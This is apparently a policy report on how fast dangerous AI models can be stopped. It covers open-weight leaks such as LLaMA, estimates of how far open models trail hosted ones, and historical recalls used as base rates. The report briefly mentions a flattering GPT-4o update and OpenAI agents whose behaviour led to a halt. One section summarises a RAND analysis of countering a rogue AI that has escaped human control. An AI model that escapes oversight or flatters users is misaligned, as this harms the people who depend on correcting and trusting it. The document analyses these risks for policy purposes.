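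A developer can also find out how much resistance to expect by switching an established model off for an hour on an announced date. Customers whose services fail during that hour have no working fallback and are the most likely to ask for an exemption in an emergency.

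## Allowing for copies of the model that cannot be recalled

A company can withdraw a hosted model in an evening only because it and its partners hold all the copies. If outsiders have the weights, the developer can still cut off its own customers, but nobody can recall the other copies or check that they have been deleted. The rollback lag is then indefinite, so the model cannot be stopped in time to prevent any harm that needs only one surviving copy, however long the harm lag is.

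According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. A hosted model is protected partly by separate software that screens requests, which anyone running a private copy can leave out. The rest of the protection comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

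Asking people to delete their copies would not help much. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request, the chance that no copy survives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who still has a copy can share it again.

A released model can also become more dangerous later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that its August model has the same base as GLM-5.2, from June, and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of an existing model. Other people with GLM-5.2's weights could try further training too, so a safety test on release day has to allow for capabilities that others may later add.

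### The LLaMA leak, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within a week, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) quotes a description of this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model leaked to the public.

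| Date (2023) | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA | 0 |
| 3 March | A download link appears on 4chan | 7 |
| 6 March | Meta asks Hugging Face to remove copies, and it complies | 10 |
| 10 March | A programmer publishes free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers | 14 |
| 20 March | Meta asks GitHub to remove a download script, and it complies the next day | 24 |
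| 6 June | Two US senators ask Meta to explain itself | 102 |
| 18 July | Meta publishes the weights of the next version, Llama 2 | 144 |

Meta's decision lag was at most three days, and the websites it contacted complied quickly. This was a good response by the standards of a hosted model, but it failed because people were sharing the files directly between their computers through BitTorrent. More than three years later, the rollback is still incomplete.

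The U.S. Senate's *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), which Richard Blumenthal signed with Josh Hawley, argues that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". That seems fair, since any approved researcher could leak the files. But the misuse the senators could already cite was minor, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is therefore strong evidence that nobody can recall weights, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the weights are dangerous.

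### How a capability spreads

Attackers don't need a copy of the model that worries people, because another model with the same ability will do. The ability can spread in four ways, and stopping AI at the company that first developed the ability affects only some of them.

| Route | Effect of a stop at the first company |
|---|---|
| Open release | Prevents the company from publishing its own weights, but not others from publishing theirs |
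| Theft of the weights | None on copies already stolen; the rest stay at risk until the company secures or deletes them |
| Training another model on the first one's answers | Cuts off new answers, but not those that people have already collected |
| Independent rediscovery | None, unless rivals stop too |

Ending customer access therefore helps most against the third route. If a company withdraws a model after a month, a rival has a month's worth of answers to train on instead of a year's. This may slow the rival down, though training on another model's answers doesn't necessarily transfer every ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was much weaker at hacking than its general scores implied.

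Rediscovery is the hardest route to block. Two graduates rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. A company that withdraws a model because of a new ability also shows its rivals that the ability is possible.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually estimate how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by giving both the same tasks. They find the earliest hosted model that did as well as the best open one and count the months between the two releases. The estimate depends mostly on which tasks they use.

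CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results if the chance of success is

**1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).**

On CAISI's reporting scale, each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

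On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model matched hosted models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them are not public, so developers could not easily prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

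*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap between open and closed models since January was four months, up from three in their group's October 2025 estimate. That gap was eight points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the same gap can look twice as long when measured by OpenAI's releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a gap of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

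UK AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old hosted model on the short tasks, but on the networks it only got as far as one that was almost seven months old. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking for the newer GLM-5.3.

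| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | Benchmarks the developer chose | 2 |
| yaroslavvb | General index | 3.4 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | 4 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some private tests | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

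The estimates conflict on whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, while UK AISI's hacking figure fell from 6–10 months in 2025. CAISI's figure also seems to have fallen. It later judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as a model from December 2025, a gap of six months.

A model's general ranking can be misleading about a particular danger. Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking based on users' preferences a week after Sol's public release, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest hosted models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never managed to run code of its choice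 in 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the best hosted models did so in 20 on average. K3's developer, Moonshot, has since published the weights.

For a claim about hacking, four to seven months is therefore the best starting range. For other dangers, the private benchmarks are probably a better guide than the public ones. All of these figures measure the time between public releases, so the gap is longer if measured from when the hosted model finishes training. UK AISI also warns that its figure does not predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jump with Mythos Preview. At the usual lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

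### When the capability reaches cheap hardware

Someone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can run it. The memory needed for the weights alone is

**number of weights × bytes per weight.**

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive but not in the memory of an ordinary computer. The smallest had 6.7 billion. Rounding each weight to half a byte makes the model slightly worse but shrinks it to about 3.4 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop.

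The best open-weight models are now much larger. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight, which would take at least four of the H200 data-centre chips that CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker would probably have to rent these chips, and a cloud company could in principle notice and refuse.

That obstacle does not last long. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The finding concerns general performance, so the delay could be longer for some dangerous abilities.

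Running the models is also getting cheaper. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

### How long the world has to prepare

In an invented case, a hosted model with a dangerous hacking ability comes out on 1 January, and its developer withdraws it on 1 February. Open-weight models gain the same ability after the usual gap. The last column shows what happens if the developer instead takes five months to notice the danger and withdraw the model.

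| Gap | Open-weight equivalent arrives | Time left, withdrawal after 1 month | Time left, withdrawal after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 March | 1 month | None: 3 months late |
| 4 months | 1 May | 3 months | None: 1 month late |
| 6.5 months | Mid-July | 5.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 8 months | 1 September | 7 months | 3 months |
| 10 months | 1 November | 9 months | 5 months |

The time left to prepare is the gap minus the time people take to recognise the danger and start work. If the gap doubles from four months to eight, the time left slightly more than doubles for a company that withdraws the model quickly. For the slow company, it rises from nothing to three months.

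With a four-month gap and a quick withdrawal, defenders have 89 days. The median organisation takes 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so almost half would still be exposed when the open-weight model arrived, even if every patch were ready on 1 February. An eight-month gap would give most organisations enough time to patch, but probably not enough to replace old equipment in hospitals or waterworks.

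Withdrawing the hosted model is still worthwhile. If criminals would have misused it at a steady rate, withdrawing it after one month prevents three quarters of the misuse during a four-month gap and seven eighths during an eight-month gap. Withdrawal prevents very little misuse after the gap ends.

Theft could end the interval early. If thieves have a 2% chance each month of stealing the weights, their chance of succeeding within eight months is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Cutting off customers does not lower that chance while the weights stay on the company's computers. A rival's hosted model could also arrive first. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview, and UK AISI found that both brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured.

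### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and thinks people should use it to build defences. She makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

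Her main objection is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Restricting the largest computing clusters may stop people from building the most advanced model, but a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and each year more people can afford one. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that even nuclear controls, which had a physical material to track, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

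Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Its length is therefore

**warning before the hosted model has the ability + gap until the ability is widely available.**

In the example above, three months' warning from tests would extend a four-month buffer to seven months. Toner wants to lengthen both periods through better forecasts and limited delays to open release. In the meantime, she suggests, governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-driven attacks, and developers could build the newest models' abilities into defensive software. She also mentions preparing for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and getting ready to produce vaccines faster. Project Glasswing was one attempt to use such an interval. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024)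 had already made the broader case that society should adapt to AI's abilities as well as try to restrict them.

The idea of a buffer is sound, but people have to start preparing defences on time. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said in early 2025 that its models were on the cusp of this. Even with a ten-month gap, open-weight models would have reached that general level around the end of 2025. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Anyone who relies on the buffer should therefore be able to say which defences are already in place.

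Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Publishing weights also helps defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can take the model away. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 away from its customers. The senators who criticised Meta acknowledged that openness helps outside researchers find and fix weaknesses, and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. UK AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research.

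The best example is probably Hugging Face's analysis of the July break-in, which it did with an open-weight model after commercial models refused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Another argument is that publishing weights may add little risk, if risk is measured, as it should be, against what attackers could do anyway. Some attackers already get round the safeguards on hosted models. If better hosted models are on sale, a weaker open one may give a competent criminal little extra help.

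Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment with the Firefox browser supports this. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Although Mozilla is unusually good at fixing its software, users were still exposed after a fix was published and before it reached their computers.

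The added risk also has to be small for every model, because nobody can take the weights back after a mistake. Delangue's argument is strong for models whose abilities defenders have had for a year, but weak for the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer could get most of the benefits by publishing that model some months later, and defenders who need it sooner could have supervised access.

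### If the AI itself is out of control

Toner does not expect adaptation to work as well against an AI system that escapes human control, because people have no experience opposing something more capable than themselves. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a system had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government.

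The most destructive option was to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer concludes that the effect on the AI would be highly uncertain, while the damage to power supplies and other essential services could be massive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the global internet would be very difficult, both technically and logistically. It would severely disrupt services that people depend on, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

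The third option was to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work and less destructive, but it is highly speculative, and people might lose control of the new programs too.

Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might work if the AI had not spread far. Planning with other countries beforehand could also make better options available. But for a system that has already spread worldwide, Vermeer finds no reliable way to complete a rollback and concludes that prevention is most important. Anyone who claims that people could halt such a system should therefore count only the time before it spreads beyond the computers those people control.

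## Checking the estimates against past recalls and bans

Developers have withdrawn only a handful of AI systems for safety reasons, most of them within days of release. People have much more experience of withdrawing drugs, aircraft and chemicals. That experience is a useful check on any promise to stop a dangerous AI within days, as long as we allow for the differences between those products and AI systems.

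### Five dangers that people eventually stopped

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, and Vioxx was a painkiller for arthritis. The Boeing 737 MAX is an airliner whose flight-control software could push the nose down if one sensor was faulty. Leaded petrol contained a lead compound that made engines run better. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that turned out to damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The times in brackets count from the date in the previous column.

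| Case | First use | First credible warning | Decision to stop | Effective end of use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | November 1961 (4 years) | November 1961 (under 2 weeks) | September 1962 in Japan (10 months) | At least 10,000 children born with malformations |
| Vioxx | May 1999 | March 2000 (10 months) | 30 September 2004 (4½ years) | Autumn 2004 (days to weeks) | Up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the US |
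| 737 MAX | May 2017 | 29 October 2018 (17 months) | 13 March 2019 (4½ months) | 13 March 2019 (hours) | 346 deaths, 157 of them after the warning |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1924 (2 years) | 1973 in the US (49 years) | July 2021 (48 years) | Over a million early deaths a year, by a UN estimate |
| CFCs | About 1930 | June 1974 (44 years) | September 1987 (13 years) | 2010 (22 years) | An ozone hole every year, probably until the 2060s or 2070s |

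Most of the harm from thalidomide came from the detection lag. West Germany had no effective drug law when the drug went on sale, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* notes that its sellers advertised it as completely safe until the end. In November 1961 the physician Widukind Lenz connected the drug with babies born without arms. The manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it in Germany less than two weeks after Lenz told the company. It acted quickly partly because the defect was so rare and conspicuous that chance could not explain it.

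The harm from thalidomide continued for months after German sales ended in November 1961. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* explains that the drug stops a baby's arms and legs from forming if the mother takes it between days 35 and 49 of pregnancy. Birth follows about eight months later, so women who took the last tablets that November had their babies in the summer of 1962.

The 737 MAX had a longer decision lag. Regulators certified the aircraft in March 2017 and airlines began flying it that May, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020). After a Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond if the nose dropped, and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, the FAA estimated that the unrepaired fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life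 of the fleet. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 more people in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. *Lawmakers fault Boeing, FAA following 737 Max investigation* (Kaji, Maile and Stoddart, 2020) quotes the committee's view that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety".

The warning might have come even earlier, in 2012, more than four years before the plane carried a passenger. In a simulator test that year, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay he considered catastrophic, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report.

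People were slow both to decide against leaded petrol and to withdraw it. Michigan Public (2021) dates the discovery of the additive to 1921, at General Motors, and NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021) reports concerns as early as 1924, when hardly any cars depended on it. Collingridge's dilemma fits this case poorly, because people had both the warning and the power to act. The United States did not begin to phase lead out until 1973. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021), 117 countries were still using it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, 97 years after the first concerns.

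### What happened to 462 medicines

Five famous cases may not be typical. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked for every prescription medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn anywhere between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected side effects. They searched medical databases, World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and textbooks. They left out herbal and over-the-counter products, and medicines that companies dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they found the dates of its launch, the earliest published report of the side effect and its first withdrawal in any country.

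| Interval | All medicines: median (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first two medians add up to 14 years, not 18, for the reason given earlier: medians of separate delays do not add.

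The middle row includes both detection time and decision time. A first report may be one doctor's letter about one patient, which is not enough for a regulator to recognise a danger. But regulators often acted on little more than that. The best evidence before the first withdrawal was a set of individual case reports in 71% of cases, and a randomised trial or a review of several trials in only 7%.

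Onakpoya and colleagues found that side effects were reported in the medical literature sooner for newer drugs, but that early reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. This is a warning for AI developers who put all their effort into monitoring, because earlier detection gives people more time to act, but the drug record gives no reason to expect them to decide faster.

Withdrawals also varied greatly between countries. Only 43 of the medicines (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. The 9% figure probably understates how often countries agree, because some of the drugs may never have been on sale in more than a few places, and the researchers had no data on where each drug had been approved. African countries withdrew far fewer medicines than others, probably because many had weak systems for monitoring drugs. *Withdrawn medicines included in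 the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines medicines that some countries have withdrawn and others officially list as essential.

It is also somewhat reassuring that fewer than 2% of the drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. Most products that pass a serious review never need an emergency stop, although the figure does not include dangers that nobody has noticed.

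### Vioxx: sales continued after the warning

The first strong warning about Vioxx came from VIGOR, a trial run by the drug's manufacturer, Merck. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The published rates were 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen.

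Merck announced the first results in March 2000. No patients had taken a placebo, so the researchers could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. They suggested the second explanation. That was possible, but naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The drug regulator was also slow to respond. Its staff prepared two reports on the heart risk in February 2001, and outside scientists urged it to demand new safety trials. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the regulator asked only for precautions on the label. Merck also controlled much of the evidence. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published account of another Merck trial left out some patients' deaths, and that its first author said the company had written the initial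 draft.

In September 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew Vioxx within about a week.

The total harm is uncertain. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. This figure comes from multiplying the polyp trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. It is probably much too high, because patients in the trial could take Vioxx for up to three years, while many ordinary users took it for weeks. The same study found no clear increase in risk during the first three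 months of use. The estimate in the table, which *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes to Graham and colleagues, covers only the United States and includes 40,000 to 60,000 deaths.

Vioxx was on sale for 1,960 days, 1,648 of them after the VIGOR announcement. If people had used it at a steady rate, about 84% of the harm would have followed that warning. Whether those four and a half years were detection lag or decision lag depends on how reasonable it was to believe the naproxen explanation. Someone who found it convincing had not yet recognised a danger. But the explanation was weak enough, and the possible harm large enough, that Merck or the regulator could at least have restricted the drug and paid for a trial to settle the question, so most of the delay looks like decision lag.

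Ordinary side-effect reports would have been even slower. In the polyp trial, about 20 in 1,000 patients on placebo had a heart attack or stroke, compared with about 36 in 1,000 on Vioxx. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen three or four cases instead of two, and had little reason to suspect the drug. The World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports passed its alert threshold for heart attacks only in the last quarter of 2004, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. By then Merck had withdrawn the drug.

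Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether better use of medical records could have revealed the risks of Vioxx sooner. They compared British patients' use of the drug shortly before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as sex or inherited risk. This method gave a clear signal with the first two years of data, while a more conventional comparison with other patients needed three.

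This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. If a regulator checked 1,000 harmless combinations of drug and illness by the usual statistical standard, about 25 would look harmful by chance. Better monitoring would also have produced the two-year signal only in May 2001, 14 months after VIGOR, and the people receiving it had already explained away the warning from that trial.

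If an AI model slightly increased the number of wrong diagnoses or bad financial decisions, the increase would be similarly hard to notice from individual complaints. The developer would have to compare large groups of users and decide beforehand how big a difference would justify withdrawing the model.

### CFCs: damage after the ban

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 because of the prediction, but other uses kept growing. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out the chemicals, on 16 September 1987. Richer countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996,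 and other countries did so by 2010.

CFCs disappear from the air slowly. If a gas has an average lifetime of τ years, the share remaining t years after the last release is

**e^(−t/τ).**

CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, has a lifetime of about 100 years in the atmosphere, so 61% of it remains after 50 years. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 50 years, so 37% of it remains by then.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. At that rate, the full return would take 75 years, until around 2075. The 2022 scientific assessment expected recovery around 2066, and Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, gives the 2070s.

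The weather changes the size of the ozone hole from year to year. NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because of unusually strong winds around Antarctica. The 2025 hole was the fifth-smallest since 1992, according to NASA (2025). Judging how well the Montreal Protocol was working by either year alone would be misleading.

The decision lag made most of the harm unavoidable, although most of the damage has come since 1987, during the rollback lag. Nobody could remove the gases once they were in the air, and their long life spread the harm over many decades. Scientists use the ozone layer of 1980 as their benchmark for recovery, and the air contained less CFC in 1974 than in 1980. If countries had stopped production soon after the 1974 warning, the hole would probably have been much smaller, or never have formed, even allowing for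 leaks from old refrigerators.

A hypothetical gas illustrates how much harm such a delay can do. The gas has a lifetime of 100 years and is harmless below 20 units. Factories release one unit a year, and the air now holds 30. If they stop today, the level takes 100 × ln(30/20) ≈ 41 years to fall to 20. If they continue for one more year, the level reaches 30.7 and takes about 43 years from then to fall to 20, so the one-year delay postpones recovery by more than three years.

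In defence of the governments involved, they had only a prediction to act on in 1974, and they agreed on a treaty within about two and a half years of the report of the ozone hole. According to Geographical, over 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals have been phased out. The treaty succeeded partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes, so hardly anyone had to give up refrigeration.

Even this ban was breached. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again afterwards. Scientists could detect the secret production at monitoring stations because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect a secret copy of a model's weights.

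### Stops that came early

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it, and Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the drug regulator, was given the application. By law, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the regulator objected. Kelsey repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in adults who had taken the drug, and asked the company for proof that the drug was safe. *Thalidomide-Revisited* gives the nerve damage as the reason the United States did not approve thalidomide.

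Kelsey blocked thalidomide because of a milder harm that had appeared sooner than the birth defects. She had asked about the drug's effects in pregnancy but did not know that it caused birth defects. She could block it because the company needed permission and had to supply the evidence, and because no American patients relied on the drug yet. The company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, so her decision did not protect everyone. About 17 affected children were born in the United States, compared with about 5,000 in West Germany.

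In 1974, biologists paused some experiments at an even earlier stage, before any accident had happened. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might infect people. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

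In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should wait. The US government issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

This pause was unusually easy to arrange. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew each other, and most depended on public funding they could lose. Companies had little money at stake. The biologists also paused only some of their work and had already planned the meeting that would decide what came next. The case is good evidence that experts can stop in time, but because the dangers turned out to be smaller than the biologists had feared, it doesn't show that stopping prevented a disaster.

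An early pause can also end in the wrong decision. In 1925, after several workers who made the lead additive for petrol had died, its manufacturer suspended sales in the United States and the Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee still had time to stop leaded petrol, but it studied drivers and garage workers for only some months. That was too short to find the harm, because lead does much of its damage slowly, especially to children. The committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research in case harm appeared later. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government did little of that research for decades.

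AI developers today look more like the petrol companies than the biologists, because they have large revenues and many competitors. But until anyone outside the company has a new model, it is like thalidomide in America. A regulator could block it without taking it away from anyone, and could act on a mild sign of trouble before learning how bad the worst trouble is.

### Using the record as a base rate

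A base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, is a sensible starting point before looking at the details of a new case. It is best to check each lag against the record separately, because a new danger may resemble Vioxx in how hard it is to notice and the 737 MAX in how easily people can stop using it.

Suppose a developer says it would decide to withdraw a model within a month of the first credible warning. Among medicines launched after 1960, at least a quarter were withdrawn from at least one market in the same calendar year as the first report of harm. Since a calendar year is much longer than a month, a quarter is a generous starting estimate of the chance that the developer would decide that quickly.

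The AI cases are faster. OpenAI acted on the flattering GPT-4o update within days, the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning, and OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests 22 days after the alert of 27 June. To combine the two records, we can treat the medicines as if they were a few extra cases:

**estimate = (weight × base rate + fast AI cases) ÷ (weight + all AI cases).**

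If the medicines count as four cases, the estimate is (4 × 0.25 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3), or 57%. If they count as eight, it is 45%. Some OpenAI employees noticed its agents' behaviour in May, 54 days before the stop, and counting that case as slow lowers the first figure to 43%. The weight is a matter of judgment, but a developer who claims 95% has to explain what makes it so different from both records, and could start by showing that it has a written trigger and has rehearsed a withdrawal.

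The spread in the medicines' delays also suggests how unpredictable such delays are. In a lognormal distribution, a quarter of cases lie more than 0.674 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. For medicines launched after 1960, the median time from first report to withdrawal was three years and a quarter took more than eight, so the log standard deviation is roughly ln(8/3) ÷ 0.674 ≈ 1.5. For all 462 medicines it is about 1.4. The earlier example assumed a log standard deviation of 1 for both the stopping time and the harm lag, and the harm lag had to be ten times the stopping time for a 95% chance of success. If the stopping time's log standard deviation is 1.4 and the harm lag's is still 1, the harm lag has to be about 17 times the stopping time.

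Of the withdrawn medicines, 9% were withdrawn worldwide, and this is the relevant figure for claims that a danger would be stopped everywhere. It is a rough guide for the reason already given, but it is a better starting point than assuming that other countries will follow the first one to act.

### Where the record misleads

The record contains only dangers that people eventually found and acted on, which makes the delays look too short. For example, regulators might withdraw 60 of 100 drugs reported to have a serious side effect, after a median of three years, and never withdraw the other 40. The median delay for all 100 is then the time taken to withdraw the fiftieth drug. With a log standard deviation of 1.4, that is about 12 years, four times the figure that a study of only the withdrawn drugs would report.

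The same problem affects recent cases more strongly. A drug launched in 2005 could appear among the 462 withdrawn drugs only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. Onakpoya and colleagues note that since 1985 more than 80% of withdrawals have come within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole set. Regulators may well have become faster, but some of the improvement probably appears because slower withdrawals had not yet happened when the data were collected.

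There is also a bias in the other direction, because people write histories of disasters but seldom of products that a company quietly dropped after a bad test. We know Kelsey was right to refuse thalidomide only because other countries sold it. If every country had refused it, people might now think she was too cautious. The five cases in the table are therefore worse than a typical danger, but we don't know by how much.

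The rollback times need the most adjustment. They depend more on control over the remaining copies than on whether the product is physical. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in hours, as with Fable 5, whereas Algeria had to use up its stock of leaded petrol. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within hours because airlines fly a limited number of aircraft from known airports. CrowdStrike's faulty update was software, but repairing the computers still took days. Copied weights are harder to deal with than any product in the table because they don't decay like CFCs or run out like a stock of petrol.

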